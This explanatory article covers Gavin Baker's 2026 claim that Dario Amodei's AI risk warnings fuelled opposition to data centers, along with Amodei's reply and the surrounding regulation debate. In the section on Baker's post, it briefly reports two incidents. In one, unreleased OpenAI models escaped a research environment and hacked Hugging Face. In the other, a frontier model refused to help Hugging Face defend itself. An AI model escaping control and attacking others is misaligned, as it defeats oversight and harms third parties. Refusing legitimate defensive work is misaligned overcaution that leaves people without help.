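# Gavin Baker's argument that Dario Amodei's AI risk warnings fed the American backlash against AI

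## Who are Gavin Baker and Dario Amodei, and what were they arguing about?

Gavin Baker is an American technology investor. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer of artificial intelligence (AI). In August 2026, Baker criticised Amodei on the podcast *All-In*, saying his warnings about AI had helped turn Americans against the technology and the data centers where its models run. Amodei replied on the social network X. He agreed that the public had a low opinion of AI and that this was a serious problem, but he attributed it to a decades-old distrust of companies and governments.

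By then, opposition to data centers had grown so much that VandeHei and Allen (2026) called it the new existential threat to AI in *Behind the Curtain*, their column for the news site Axios. Baker and Amodei were also continuing an older argument about whether government should regulate the most powerful AI systems, and about who gains if it does. David Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, had been fighting Anthropic over that question since the previous autumn.

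### Gavin Baker

Baker worked at Fidelity Investments, one of the largest American fund managers, from 1999 to 2017, according to SALT's short professional profile, *Gavin Baker*. From 2009 he managed its OTC Portfolio, and from 2013 he helped lead its venture capital investing, the buying of stakes in young private companies. In 2019 he founded Atreides Management, where he is managing partner and chief investment officer. The Marque's *Gavin Baker’s Biography* calls Atreides a "crossover fund": it invests in technology and consumer companies both before and after they list on a stock exchange.

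Baker is also a widely heard and optimistic commentator on the AI boom. In July 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reissued *Is AI a Bubble?* (Baker and George, 2026), a conversation between Baker and one of its partners. In it, he explained why he thinks today's spending on AI differs fundamentally from the internet bubble around 2000. His expertise is in markets and the economics of computing, whereas his claim about Amodei concerned public opinion.

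### Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until he left in 2021 to start Anthropic (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'*). Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

By mid-August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* That was up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. It was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, which Kahn expected as early as that autumn. By late November, Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion,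 Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

Anthropic is just as well known for warning about the AI it sells. Nolan describes the company as built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and Amodei has spoken for years about dangers ranging from lost jobs to catastrophe. He also calls for laws. In June 2026 he told ABC News that government should be able, "in a narrow way", to block the release of unsafe AI (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). Anthropic has long said that it builds the technology despite these fears because powerful AI is coming anyway, and developers who worry about it should be among those leading its development.

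### Data centers, frontier models and open-weight models

An AI company needs computers to train its models and to run them. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Training adjusts these numbers using an enormous amount of text and other data until the model becomes good at its tasks. Running the finished model also takes computing power, since every question a user types requires new calculations. Training and running both happen in data centers, which house thousands of specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them.

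Both building and using AI increase the demand for computing. AI developers have found that a model's performance improves as they put more resources into building it, a pattern they call scaling laws, so a company that wants a better model usually buys more computing. And the more people use AI, the more computing it takes to serve them. Lorica (2026) makes this second point against opponents of data center construction in *The AI Data Center Backlash Has a Blind Spot*, arguing that if AI keeps spreading through science, medicine, manufacturing and government, somebody has to build the machines. But Lorica concedes that data centers strain power systems, that it is often unclear who will pay for the extra supply, and that the places that host them bear burdens that data center developers' press releases leave out.

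The industry measures these projects by the electricity they draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Baker estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs about $60 billion to build on land, according to *对冲基金经理Gavin Baker：教科书式的IPO执行*, a June 2026 article by 许 for a Chinese financial news site. About $25 billion goes on power and cooling, and $35 billion on chips, memory and networking equipment. At these prices, a town council that rejects a single large site can disrupt a very big company's plans.

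The dispute over regulation also involves a distinction between frontier companies and the makers of open-weight models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access to the models. The maker of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. People in this dispute often call such models "open source".

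A government can restrict access to a model when one company holds the weights, but not once thousands of people have copied them. In June 2026, as Kahn mentions, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. People who fear concentrated power see the difficulty of restricting open-weight models as their great merit, while those who fear misuse see it as their great danger, because nobody can recall a model that turns out to be useful for attacks.

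Amodei's position falls somewhere in between, though his critics tend to place it nearer to a ban than he does. In July 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed an industry letter on open AI together with OpenAI and the software company Palantir. Anthropic did not sign, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, criticised its stance. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, but he disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*). He also doubts that publishing weights spreads power as widely as its advocates hope. A downloaded model still needs chips to run on, so he thinks power merely shifts to whoever owns the most computing capacity (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

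### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

*All-In* is a talk show where technology investors discuss business and politics. Sacks, a venture capitalist and one of its hosts, was President Trump's "AI and crypto czar", the informal title of the White House's chief adviser on both subjects. He left that post before Baker came on the show.

David Sacks made his best-known attack on Anthropic while he was still the White House AI and crypto czar. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote a post on X that described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", powerful and hard to predict. Sacks replied on October 14 that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*.

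Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains influence over the agency meant to regulate it. Sacks meant something more specific. A frightened public demands strict rules, and complying with them costs money because a company must hire lawyers, run tests and file reports. A firm with billions in revenue can easily afford this, but a startup may not survive it, and someone who gives a model away for free may have no way to pay at all. The rules therefore reduce competition, which benefits the company that raised the alarm. On this reading, Amodei's warnings are a business strategy, whether or not he also believes them.

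Nvidia made the charge before Sacks did, accusing Amodei in the summer of 2025 of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" (Fortune, 2025). Sacks added the weight of his office and two policy arguments, which *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) sets out. He feared that separate state laws would become a "patchwork" that stifles American companies, and that the United States would then lose an AI race with China. Anthropic, on the other side of this ongoing dispute, had opposed a proposal for federal preemption, a national law that would have blocked state AI rules for ten years. It was also the only major AI developer to support SB 53, a California law that requires the leading companies to be more open about safety.

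Amodei published a reply on October 21. He stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) notes that he mentioned a friendly meeting with Trump that July. He said that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard and had backed the California bill because Congress was moving too slowly. He pointed out that the bill's financial threshold exempts startups. This is a fair reply to the part of the charge about startups, since the bill does not apply to them. Whether it also answers the worry about open-weight models depends on which rules come next.

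Others took sides, including some with money at stake. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who ran the rival developer xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sacks denied that he was singling Anthropic out. He noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and accused the company of presenting itself as an enemy of the administration. The quarrel was still going on ten months later, when Baker made his criticism.

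### What each of them stood to gain or lose

All three men had a stake in how people answered the question Baker raised, so it makes sense to look for evidence from other sources. But that stake is a poor reason to call any of them wrong, because someone who owns shares in a company can still be right about why a county rejects a data center.

Baker has invested heavily in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as 许 reported. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at $135 a share, raising about $85.7 billion, according to 中国证券报's *最高10年100倍回报，谁重仓了SpaceX？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on its shareholders. Within two days the share price had risen more than 30%, and Baker was saying that SpaceX might turn out to be the most important company in human history. By then SpaceX had merged with xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude.

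Baker does not necessarily profit when Anthropic suffers. SpaceX also rents out computing, and Anthropic is listed among its customers, so a weaker Anthropic could mean a weaker customer. Baker's advice does not look much like sabotage either. He wanted Amodei to present AI in a more positive light, and if that worked, it would help Anthropic along with the rest of the industry.

Baker has a more direct interest in construction. In a later conversation with George, which 龙 reported around the start of September in *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker：所有人都在担心AI过度建设*, Baker said that companies can earn back the cost of a gigawatt of computing in nine or ten months, which he called very rare in his career. He worried that the industry would build too little and that AI would become more expensive as a result. When George predicted that opponents of data centers would one day complain that only the rich could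 afford computing, Baker blamed the shortage on their refusal to let the industry build. This view gives him reason to resent Amodei, whose words he believes make building harder. But Baker also expects SpaceX, which he has bet on, to eventually put computing into orbit at about half the cost of building on land, if its Starship rocket becomes fully reusable. If he is right, local resistance could send business to SpaceX.

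Amodei had much more money at stake. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about $200 billion in nearly equal parts, or roughly $28 billion each, according to an October 2026 headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. With a share sale approaching, he was unlikely to welcome the idea that he had personally damaged his industry's reputation, and an explanation based on decades of public distrust clears him of most of the blame. But Anthropic needs data centers as badly as its rivals do. If warnings stop construction, Amodei has been hurting his own company, which weakens the theory that he warns for profit. Sacks's supporters would reply that friendly regulation is worth that harm. Anthropic does spend on politics. Fortune (2025) reported that it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety and regulation against groups funded by OpenAI's investors.

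Sacks had a professional stake in the argument, since venture capitalists back the kind of young company that he says regulation would crush. His reputation was also at stake, because he had spent ten months saying that Anthropic trades on fear, and now a well-known investor had come on his show to say that the fear was damaging the whole industry.

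## What exactly did Baker say, and how did the exchange unfold?

The exchange took about two days. *All-In* released its episode on Friday, August 14, 2026, and an Anthropic researcher denied part of it the same day. Baker posted his long criticism of Amodei on Saturday, and Amodei answered that evening. Baker said different things on the podcast and in the post, though press accounts tended to combine them. On the podcast, he passed on a rumour about Amodei's ambitions for Anthropic. His accusation that Amodei was helping opponents of data centers came mainly in the post.

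### The podcast

Baker was praising Anthropic when he made the remark that started the quarrel. He said people he trusted had told him Amodei believed that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point" (quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*). The Chinese technology writer 瓦砾村夫 (2026) translated more of the conversation and named the speakers in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*. In that translation, Baker called this the "Anthropic maximalist" vision, in which there would be only Anthropic and governments. He was sure that Anthropic had models more advanced than Fable, and he thought the company was executing very well. But he probably wouldn't bet on it becoming the world's only private company, and he joked that it was still a long way from recovering rockets.

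Kahn describes the vision a little differently, as one where only Anthropic and the US government decide who gets access to extremely powerful AI. Baker's words, as 瓦砾村夫 translates them, are about which companies would be left, not who controls the technology.

Jason Calacanis, another of the hosts, made fun of the idea. He said somebody might still want to fly you a burrito or drive you home, and named the delivery company Zipline and the taxi services Uber and Waymo. Sacks took the idea more seriously. He called it "hubristic", a word Kahn quotes, and compared it to the hubris of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who went to prison for fraud. He thought it might be a bad sign for Anthropic. Baker added that he would certainly advise Amodei never to say such a thing to anyone again.

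This is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks. Baker had not heard the remark himself, and he gave no names, date or occasion. Several people told him about it, but they could all have heard it from the same person. Even if Amodei did say something like it, the meaning would depend on how he said it. He has written about the danger of wealth and power collecting in very few hands, so a remark about one company outlasting all the others could have been a boast, a joke or a warning.

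In the episode, the speakers blamed the media, an inaccurate book and China for Americans' opposition to data centers. A day later, Baker gave a different explanation for the backlash.

### Anthropic's denials

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, replied on X on Friday that the story was "completely false". He said that he liked Baker's views, but that whoever had told Baker the story was lying to support a narrative that certain people badly wanted the public to believe. According to Douglas, these people contradict themselves by saying that Anthropic has no moat, meaning no lasting advantage over its competitors, and in the next sentence that it could become so powerful that no other company survives.

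Douglas also posted a screenshot of a passage headed "Economic concentration of power" from one of Amodei's essays. Amodei argues there that once wealth is concentrated enough, a few people can steer policy while ordinary people lose their economic leverage, and the bargain that holds a democracy together may fail. Douglas said this was among the things Anthropic feared most, that governments should not let any company have so much influence, and that the world needs competition and capitalism. He called AI the most competitive market in the world, with the largest companies all trying to offer smarter and cheaper models.

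The screenshot shows that Amodei has publicly treated this kind of concentration as a danger, but it can't show what he said in private. Although Douglas was defending capitalism, he ended by writing that it would become very strange after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), and that companies would become something different. If people at Anthropic often talk like this, an outsider might hear a remark about the future of companies and repeat it as a prediction about Anthropic. But this is only a guess, and neither Baker nor Douglas offered it.

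Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, was blunter, writing that Amodei had never said it and calling the story "complete and utter nonsense", the phrase Kahn quotes. Both denials came from people who work for Anthropic, which was then preparing its IPO, so they had a strong motive to deny the story. But unlike Baker's informants, both spoke under their own names.

### Baker's post

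Baker answered Douglas on X on Saturday, August 15. English-language reports quoted only phrases from his answer, and the fullest published text is a Chinese translation by 瓦砾村夫. The words in quotation marks below are therefore Baker's own English, and the rest is paraphrase.

Baker began by thanking Douglas "for setting the record straight". The larger issue, he wrote, was that "multiple very serious people in Silicon Valley" had heard some version of the story and believed it because it was "consistent with Dario's public messaging". Amodei attached these opening lines to his own reply.

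The question on Friday was whether Amodei had said a particular thing, and a denial could count as evidence against it. On Saturday Baker asked instead why people believed Amodei had said it, which no denial from Anthropic could settle. Baker accepted the correction, at least in form, but he didn't say that his informants had been wrong, and he then used the popularity of their story as evidence about Amodei.

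To show that the story fitted Amodei's views, Baker pointed to the essay that Douglas had posted. In it, Amodei argues that AI could endanger humanity in several ways and concentrate economic power to an extreme degree, and that it therefore needs careful regulation. Baker is right that someone who expects AI to concentrate power could also expect one company to end up with all of it. But Amodei was describing an outcome he wants to prevent, while in the rumour he looks forward to it. The essay therefore makes it a little more plausible that he expects this outcome, but rather less plausible that he wants it.

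Baker agreed that AI carries potential risks and believed that Amodei was raising them in good faith. This separates him from Sacks, who alleged regulatory capture. Baker's complaint in the post doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere.

He then set out a choice that he said the podcast had also discussed. Anyone who thinks AI might be dangerous can use regulation to reserve it for "a chosen few companies and politicians", or can make it available to as many people as possible. For Baker, the question was whether AI is too dangerous to centralise or to decentralise. He allowed that both sides have reasonable arguments, but he strongly agreed with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In a late July opinion piece in *The Wall Street Journal*, Zuckerberg had argued that it is itself dangerous to see "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path, and that trusting an absolute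 power to be benevolent has not gone well historically. Reece (2026), who posted the passage on his blog, found it hard to read as anything but a veiled criticism of Anthropic, and thought it ironic coming from Meta, which had itself concentrated so much power on the web.

Baker wanted as many AI systems as possible to exist, to maximise the chance that one of them would share his values. On this point he again quoted Amodei's essay, this time a sentence about keeping AI in check through a balance of power among many systems, as people do with one another. But Amodei introduces that idea with the words "some may object", or something close to them, and is reporting an argument that others might make against him. Baker was free to agree with it, but the quotation doesn't show that Amodei does.

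Baker then wrote that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation, because his messaging had failed to bring about the kind he wanted. He gave two reasons. The first was that in July, unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Baker said that the only remedy had been an open-source model, and that this had probably ended any chance of strict regulation in the near future. According to Signal/Noise's *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American frontier model, which refused because it could not tell defenders from attackers, and then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Baker's second reason was that practically every large company except Anthropic had signed "Jensen's letter", the July letter on open AI from Nvidia, whose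 chief executive is Jensen Huang.

Baker then turned to data centers, writing that Amodei's statements had been a huge help to the effort to ban them in the United States. He suspected that groups campaigning against data centers would run advertisements with clips of Amodei warning how dangerous AI could be for humanity. Baker argued that Amodei's well-meant work for regulation was now making it less likely that AI would benefit Americans, or anyone else. He wanted a future in which AI cured most diseases and gave people long lives in a world as abundant as that of *Star Trek*, and he thought AI had a reasonable chance of bringing it about.

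The dispute centres on these few sentences, which contain very little evidence. The advertisements were a prediction. Baker cited no poll and named no town where residents had rejected a data center because of something Amodei said. He may still have been right, but in the post he stated the effect as a fact.

Elon Musk had already made a similar complaint about Amodei's tone in July. He told *The Economist* that Amodei was a very principled man who cared about the future of the world, but that he had created a problem for himself by describing Mythos, another of Anthropic's models, as terrifying and then announcing that Anthropic would release it. Musk said that doing this naturally alarms people. Baker's post extended the complaint from one badly handled release to a political movement against the whole industry.

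Baker ended by writing that Amodei should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry", because he was about to run one of the most important companies in the world and the push for regulation had failed, at least for now. The wording comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026), which drew on a TechCrunch report from August 16. Baker added that if AI did turn out to need regulation, Amodei would argue for it more effectively later, because people would remember that he had been open to the alternative. He also repeated the praise he had given on the podcast, calling Anthropic a remarkable company with deep competitive advantages. He wrote that a few months earlier he had seen nationalisation by the government as the main risk to the company, and he blamed that risk on Amodei's own words and actions.

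Baker soon did some of this advocacy himself. By the end of August he had posted a six-part case for data centers on X, and Huang and other technology leaders quickly shared it, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026).

### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied in two long posts on X on August 15, at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time according to Signal/Noise. He rarely posts there, and 8.5 million people had seen the reply by midday on Sunday. In one post, he rejected the choice Baker posed between concentrating AI and distributing it, and denied that he had lost on regulation. In the other, he defended the balance of his public statements and attributed the public's hostility toward AI to distrust.

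About twenty minutes later Baker replied in a much milder tone. He praised Amodei for debating such difficult subjects openly, which he thought was a good way to build public trust, and agreed that the best thing the industry could do was to actually cure cancer. He said Amodei's essays had always been excellent. But given human psychology, he thought giving risk and opportunity equal weight might still emphasize risk too much, and he accepted that reasonable people could disagree about this.

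This was a much weaker claim than Baker had made earlier that day. He had first written that Amodei was reducing humanity's chances of a wonderful future, and now said only that Amodei had perhaps got the proportions wrong. He didn't withdraw what he had said about data centers, though, and most of the later argument was about his stronger, earlier claim.

Neither of Amodei's posts mentioned the remark about the only private company in the world. Kahn wrote in his summary that Amodei said AI's tendency to concentrate power is very different from only one or a few companies existing, but the posts contain no such sentence. Sacks correctly pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim. This is weak evidence for the rumour, because Amodei was answering a post in which Baker had already thanked Douglas for correcting the story, and de Marigny denied it on the company's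 behalf. Still, Amodei wrote at length that evening and could easily have added a one-line denial.

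## How does Baker's argument work, step by step?

Baker never laid out his argument in order, and he left out some of the steps connecting Amodei's warnings to a cancelled data center. Here is the argument with the missing steps filled in as favourably to Baker as possible.

1. *Most of what Amodei tells the public about AI is negative.* Baker says this, although his second reply softened it. Amodei considers his messaging "about equally balanced", as PYMNTS quotes him.
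2. *Amodei gives these warnings in order to win strict regulation.* Baker says this too.
3. *The regulation did not come.* This is what Baker meant by "lost the argument". Amodei disagrees, because he supports the testing of frontier models that the Trump administration reportedly plans.
4. *The fear remained and spread.* Baker doesn't say this. He goes straight from Amodei's statements to their usefulness for opponents of data centers, but the argument needs an audience that heard the warnings, believed them and stayed frightened.
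5. *Frightened people oppose data centers.* Baker says that Amodei's statements helped the effort to ban them, but the only mechanism he offered was the advertisements he expected campaigners to run.
6. *Fewer and later data centers slow American AI and help China.* Baker has said this in pieces. Kahn reports that he fears for AI companies' business and for American leadership. In Shortform's *Anthropic's $2T IPO, Zuck's AI Manifesto, Nvidia's $500B AI Bet, Grok's Comeback* (2026), a summary of the August 14 podcast, he accuses the Chinese Communist Party of funding activism against data centers to weaken American AI.
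7. *So Amodei should speak more about AI's benefits.* This is Baker's own advice, and Benzinga reports that he gave advances in medicine as an example.

The failure to win regulation matters to Baker's argument mainly because it removes a benefit that might have justified the warnings. If they had produced good rules, Amodei could say the rules were worth some hostility to AI, but Baker thinks they produced none. Fear could turn people against data centers whether or not Congress passed a law. A supporter of Baker could still argue that the lack of regulation adds to the backlash, because people who are afraid of AI and see nobody regulating it will fight the part they can influence. A resident of Ohio has no say in how Anthropic tests its models, but can oppose a data center at a zoning meeting. This would strengthen Baker's argument, but Amodei would also have a good reply, that the obvious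 remedy is to pass the regulation.

### How much did the warnings matter?

Baker's criticism has circulated in stronger and weaker versions. In PYMNTS's account, Baker contended that the warnings "helped drive" a backlash, while Kahn at one point describes the criticism as the claim that Amodei's statements were "responsible for turning the public against AI". Amodei denied only that the public's negative view was "primarily caused" by him or other AI leaders. Baker wrote of a huge help to the backlash, which is less than a main cause, so both men could be right. Someone could also hold that Amodei was unwise to give the warnings even if everything in them was true.

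It is easy to show that the warnings contributed to the backlash and hard to rule it out, because they contributed if opposition to data centers would have been even slightly weaker without them. One county where campaigners used a clip of Amodei to win over a few wavering officials would be enough. A survey experiment would give better evidence. Researchers would show some randomly chosen people Amodei's warnings, show others something unrelated, and then ask everyone about a data center near their home. If the people who saw the warnings were more opposed, the warnings can have the effect Baker describes. If a large experiment found no difference, and campaigners rarely mentioned AI's dangers in their leaflets or at hearings, even the claim that the warnings contributed would be doubtful. A poll showing that people who fear AI also dislike data centers would be much weaker evidence, because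 a general distrust of technology companies could cause both attitudes.

Calling the warnings the main cause means that most of the backlash would disappear without them. If so, opposition should have grown as the warnings did, and it should be about as strong in places with no proposed data center as it is near one. Opponents should also talk more about the dangers of AI than about their electricity bills.

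The timing counts against this claim. Fortune (2026) points out that data centers were not yet a political issue in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google and began warning about the technology. Opposition to them still barely existed in May 2024, when the senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. Fortune puts the turning point at around February 2026. So the early warnings weren't enough to start a backlash by themselves. They may have had a delayed effect, or mattered only once construction reached people's towns. The backlash could also have amplified the warnings, since existing hostility can give a warning a much larger audience. Fortune notes that Hinton had no public backlash to "piggyback onto".

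Proving that warnings about AI caused the backlash wouldn't prove that Amodei's did, because Hinton and many others have given such warnings too. Baker and Sacks have also named other causes. According to Shortform, Baker said on the podcast that fears about water came from a book that overestimated data centers' water use by a factor of 100,000. *YouTube Research · April 19, 2026* (bsbarkur, 2026) summarises a three-part theory that Sacks had offered in April to explain why data centers are unpopular. One part was people's fear of higher electricity bills, and another was "astroturfing" by AI doomers, meaning organised campaigns that pose as spontaneous ones.

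Whether Amodei was unwise depends on what his warnings achieved as well as the harm they did. A survey experiment could help here too, by comparing a bare warning with one that also describes AI's benefits, and measuring both support for safety testing and opposition to data centers. Baker's case would be strong if the more hopeful version won just as much support for testing and caused less hostility, and weak if the bare warning won more support for testing and did not change opinions of data centers.

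### What a delayed data center costs

AI companies usually charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Once all of a company's chips are in use, it has to turn customers away, limit how much they use, or raise prices until some of them leave. It can instead move chips from training to serving customers, but that delays its next model. The chips also need electricity, so a company can buy plenty of them and still not have enough power to run them.

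Baker thinks demand has barely begun to grow. According to 龙, he guesses that fewer than 10 million of the world's 1.5 billion knowledge workers are heavy, paying users of AI. At his own firm, token use rose a hundredfold between March and August.

He also gave figures that suggest what a delay costs. He used numbers from Nebius and CoreWeave, which rent out computing, to put the price of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, somewhat below his June estimate. He expects the owner to recover that in nine or ten months, or about $5 billion a month. But customers may pay $25 billion to $30 billion of this in advance, for computing that the owner still has to supply. The rest comes in at roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a month. A month's delay postpones this income, and the owner loses some of it if customers go elsewhere, prices fall in the meantime, or land and chips already paid for stand idle.

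Politics is only one cause of construction delays. The speakers on *All-In* thought the biggest bottleneck was energy, especially turbine blades for power generation, which only a handful of factories make, and those factories already work around the clock. If a project would have waited two years for its turbines anyway, a county that blocks it for one of those years delays the developer very little.

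Some investors may gain from a shortage. George told Baker that it could last until 2028 and that political resistance would delay construction further. Baker repeated a suggestion by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that tokens could become ten times as expensive. Companies that already own working data centers would then earn more, while those that rent capacity, such as Anthropic, would pay more. Sharon Goldman's *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* (2026) already covered the deal alongside the backlash in May. Harry and Anthony, who write an AI newsletter, cite an Axios report that the computing from this deal costs Anthropic $15 billion a year.

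In April, Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host, said that developers were cancelling about 40% of contested projects, more than double the previous year's rate, with $162 billion of construction at stake (summarised in Shortform, 2026). In August, Wilkins (2026) put the amount under threat at $130 billion. Both figures measure investment at risk rather than money lost, because a developer can move a project to another county or spend the money on something else. Still, if Amodei's warnings accounted for only a twentieth of the $162 billion, that would be about $8 billion, so Baker's complaint can be serious even if the warnings weren't the main cause.

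The claim about China needs more support. If one county rejects a data center, the developer may build it in Texas instead. The United States falls behind only if it ends up with much less total computing than it otherwise would, and if China can take advantage of the delay. Sacks and the host David Friedberg make arguments about regulation that don't depend on opposition to data centers. Kahn quotes Sacks's claim that a federal agency for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" by making models wait for approval. A week after Baker's appearance, Friedberg argued that overregulation could push the leading laboratories offshore, according to Shortform (2026).

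The August 14 episode also included the remark that political obstacles protect investors by keeping the industry from building too much, which goes against Baker's view of delay. Companies have to commit money to data centers long before they know how many customers they will have. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic, which is why it spends more cautiously than the largest cloud companies (reported in Fortune, 2026). Those companies have signed leases worth $1.5 trillion, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Harry and Anthony mention, and about $1 trillion of this is for leases that haven't started.

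Baker has used similar reasoning. *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of his interview on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, has a chapter on avoiding an AI bubble. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. According to Podcast Digest's summary, *Watts, Wafers, and the Future of AI Infra*, Baker says that if TSMC made as many chips as Nvidia wants, Nvidia could sell $2 trillion to $3 trillion worth in 2026 and 2027, which would be too many. He thinks the industry should "throw a party for TSMC" if there is no bubble.

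A county that refuses a data center could also protect investors from overbuilding, but more crudely than TSMC does. TSMC limits how many chips anyone can buy, whereas a county can leave a company with chips it has already bought and no building to put them in. If Baker is wrong that the industry is now building too little, opponents of data centers may be saving some investors a great deal of money.

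### Should Amodei change his message?

Baker could be right about all of these causes and consequences, but if Amodei's warnings are accurate, it still doesn't follow that he should talk more about medicine. People who learn of a real danger have good reason to be afraid, and hearing about future cures might cheer them up without making them any safer. Amodei made a similar point in a June essay. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI just needs "better marketing" and argued that the public worries because the risks are real.

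Baker's advice also assumes that a more hopeful message would work, which Amodei doubts. In the second of his August posts, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Amodei wrote that the promise to cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people think it is deceptive. Axios reports that Build American AI, an industry advocacy group with $50 million to spend on defending data centers in states such as Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, is emphasizing jobs, lower taxes and an industrial revival rather than medicine. Baker's own six-part case for data centers included an argument about water, and if people are worried about water, a speech by Amodei about cancer doesn't address their concern.

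A defender of Baker could reply that a true warning can still be badly framed. People who hear that AI might destroy humanity, but not what to do about it, may oppose whatever part of AI is closest to them. Amodei wants the government to test frontier models, and blocking a data center in Wisconsin doesn't accomplish that. On this view, he should keep giving the warning but always include the remedy he supports, and say plainly that he isn't calling for a ban on data centers.

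The defender could also say that even a true and well-framed warning may do more harm than good. This reply is strongest if we accept Anthropic's own assumption that careful developers should be among the leaders. If hostility to data centers slows Anthropic while less careful developers carry on, the warnings have made the danger worse.

But this reply works only if the warnings have achieved very little and slower progress is bad. Amodei disputes the first claim and doesn't entirely accept the second. In the first of his August posts, he described a policy of "modulating the pace of the very best models" while leaving companies that are catching up free to continue. Local bans on data centers are a poor way to do this, because they also reduce the computing available to those companies. Amodei therefore has his own reasons to oppose such bans publicly, and he could do so without withdrawing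 any of his warnings about the models.

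## Were Amodei's warnings as negative as Baker said?

Baker's argument starts from the claim that most of what Amodei tells the public about AI is bad news. Amodei has written at length about the benefits of AI, but mostly in one essay in October 2024, and his best-known statements since then have been warnings.

### The benefits essay and the jobs forecast

The 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is about 14,000 words long. *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, lists its five subjects as biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance, and work and meaning. Amodei imagines the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", his term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once. He suggests that such systems might make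 the economy grow by 10–20% a year, and even at 10% it would double in a little over seven years.

Amodei wrote the essay because he "didn't feel the AI industry was painting an inspiring enough picture", according to his August post, which PYMNTS quotes. In 2024, Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* called his view optimistic and teased him for complaining that other AI chiefs were too grandiose and then going "pretty big himself".

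Seven months later he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, the forecast that people now associate with him. He mentioned benefits in the same interview, describing a possible world in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year, but a fifth of people have no job. Axios put "white-collar bloodbath" in its headline.

Amodei limited his forecast to junior office jobs, gave a range of years, and said "could". Others soon dropped some of these qualifications. In August 2025, Lichtenberg wrote in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei had predicted AI "would wipe out half of all white-collar jobs". A year later Ma also left out "entry-level". That omission makes the forecast much more alarming, because most office workers are not in entry-level jobs. Amodei has complained about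 a different mistake, that some people missed the range of years and thought he was saying AI was already displacing workers. He agreed that it probably wasn't.

But his full view of jobs is darker than the forecast. He set it out in January 2026 in a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices, and wages rose. Amodei thinks AI could go the same way, but he "would bet pretty strongly against it". One reason is that AI may change work faster than people can retrain. Another is that a farmhand could learn to run a factory machine, but AI may be able to do both the old job and the new one. He also fears that AI is working its way up from less able workers to more able ones, which would leave some people with nothing to retrain for. And AI companies look for whatever their models still do badly and train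 the next model to do it, so the gaps that people might fill keep closing. "In the end AI will be able to do everything," he writes. Someone who thinks Amodei predicted the end of most jobs is therefore mainly wrong about the timing.

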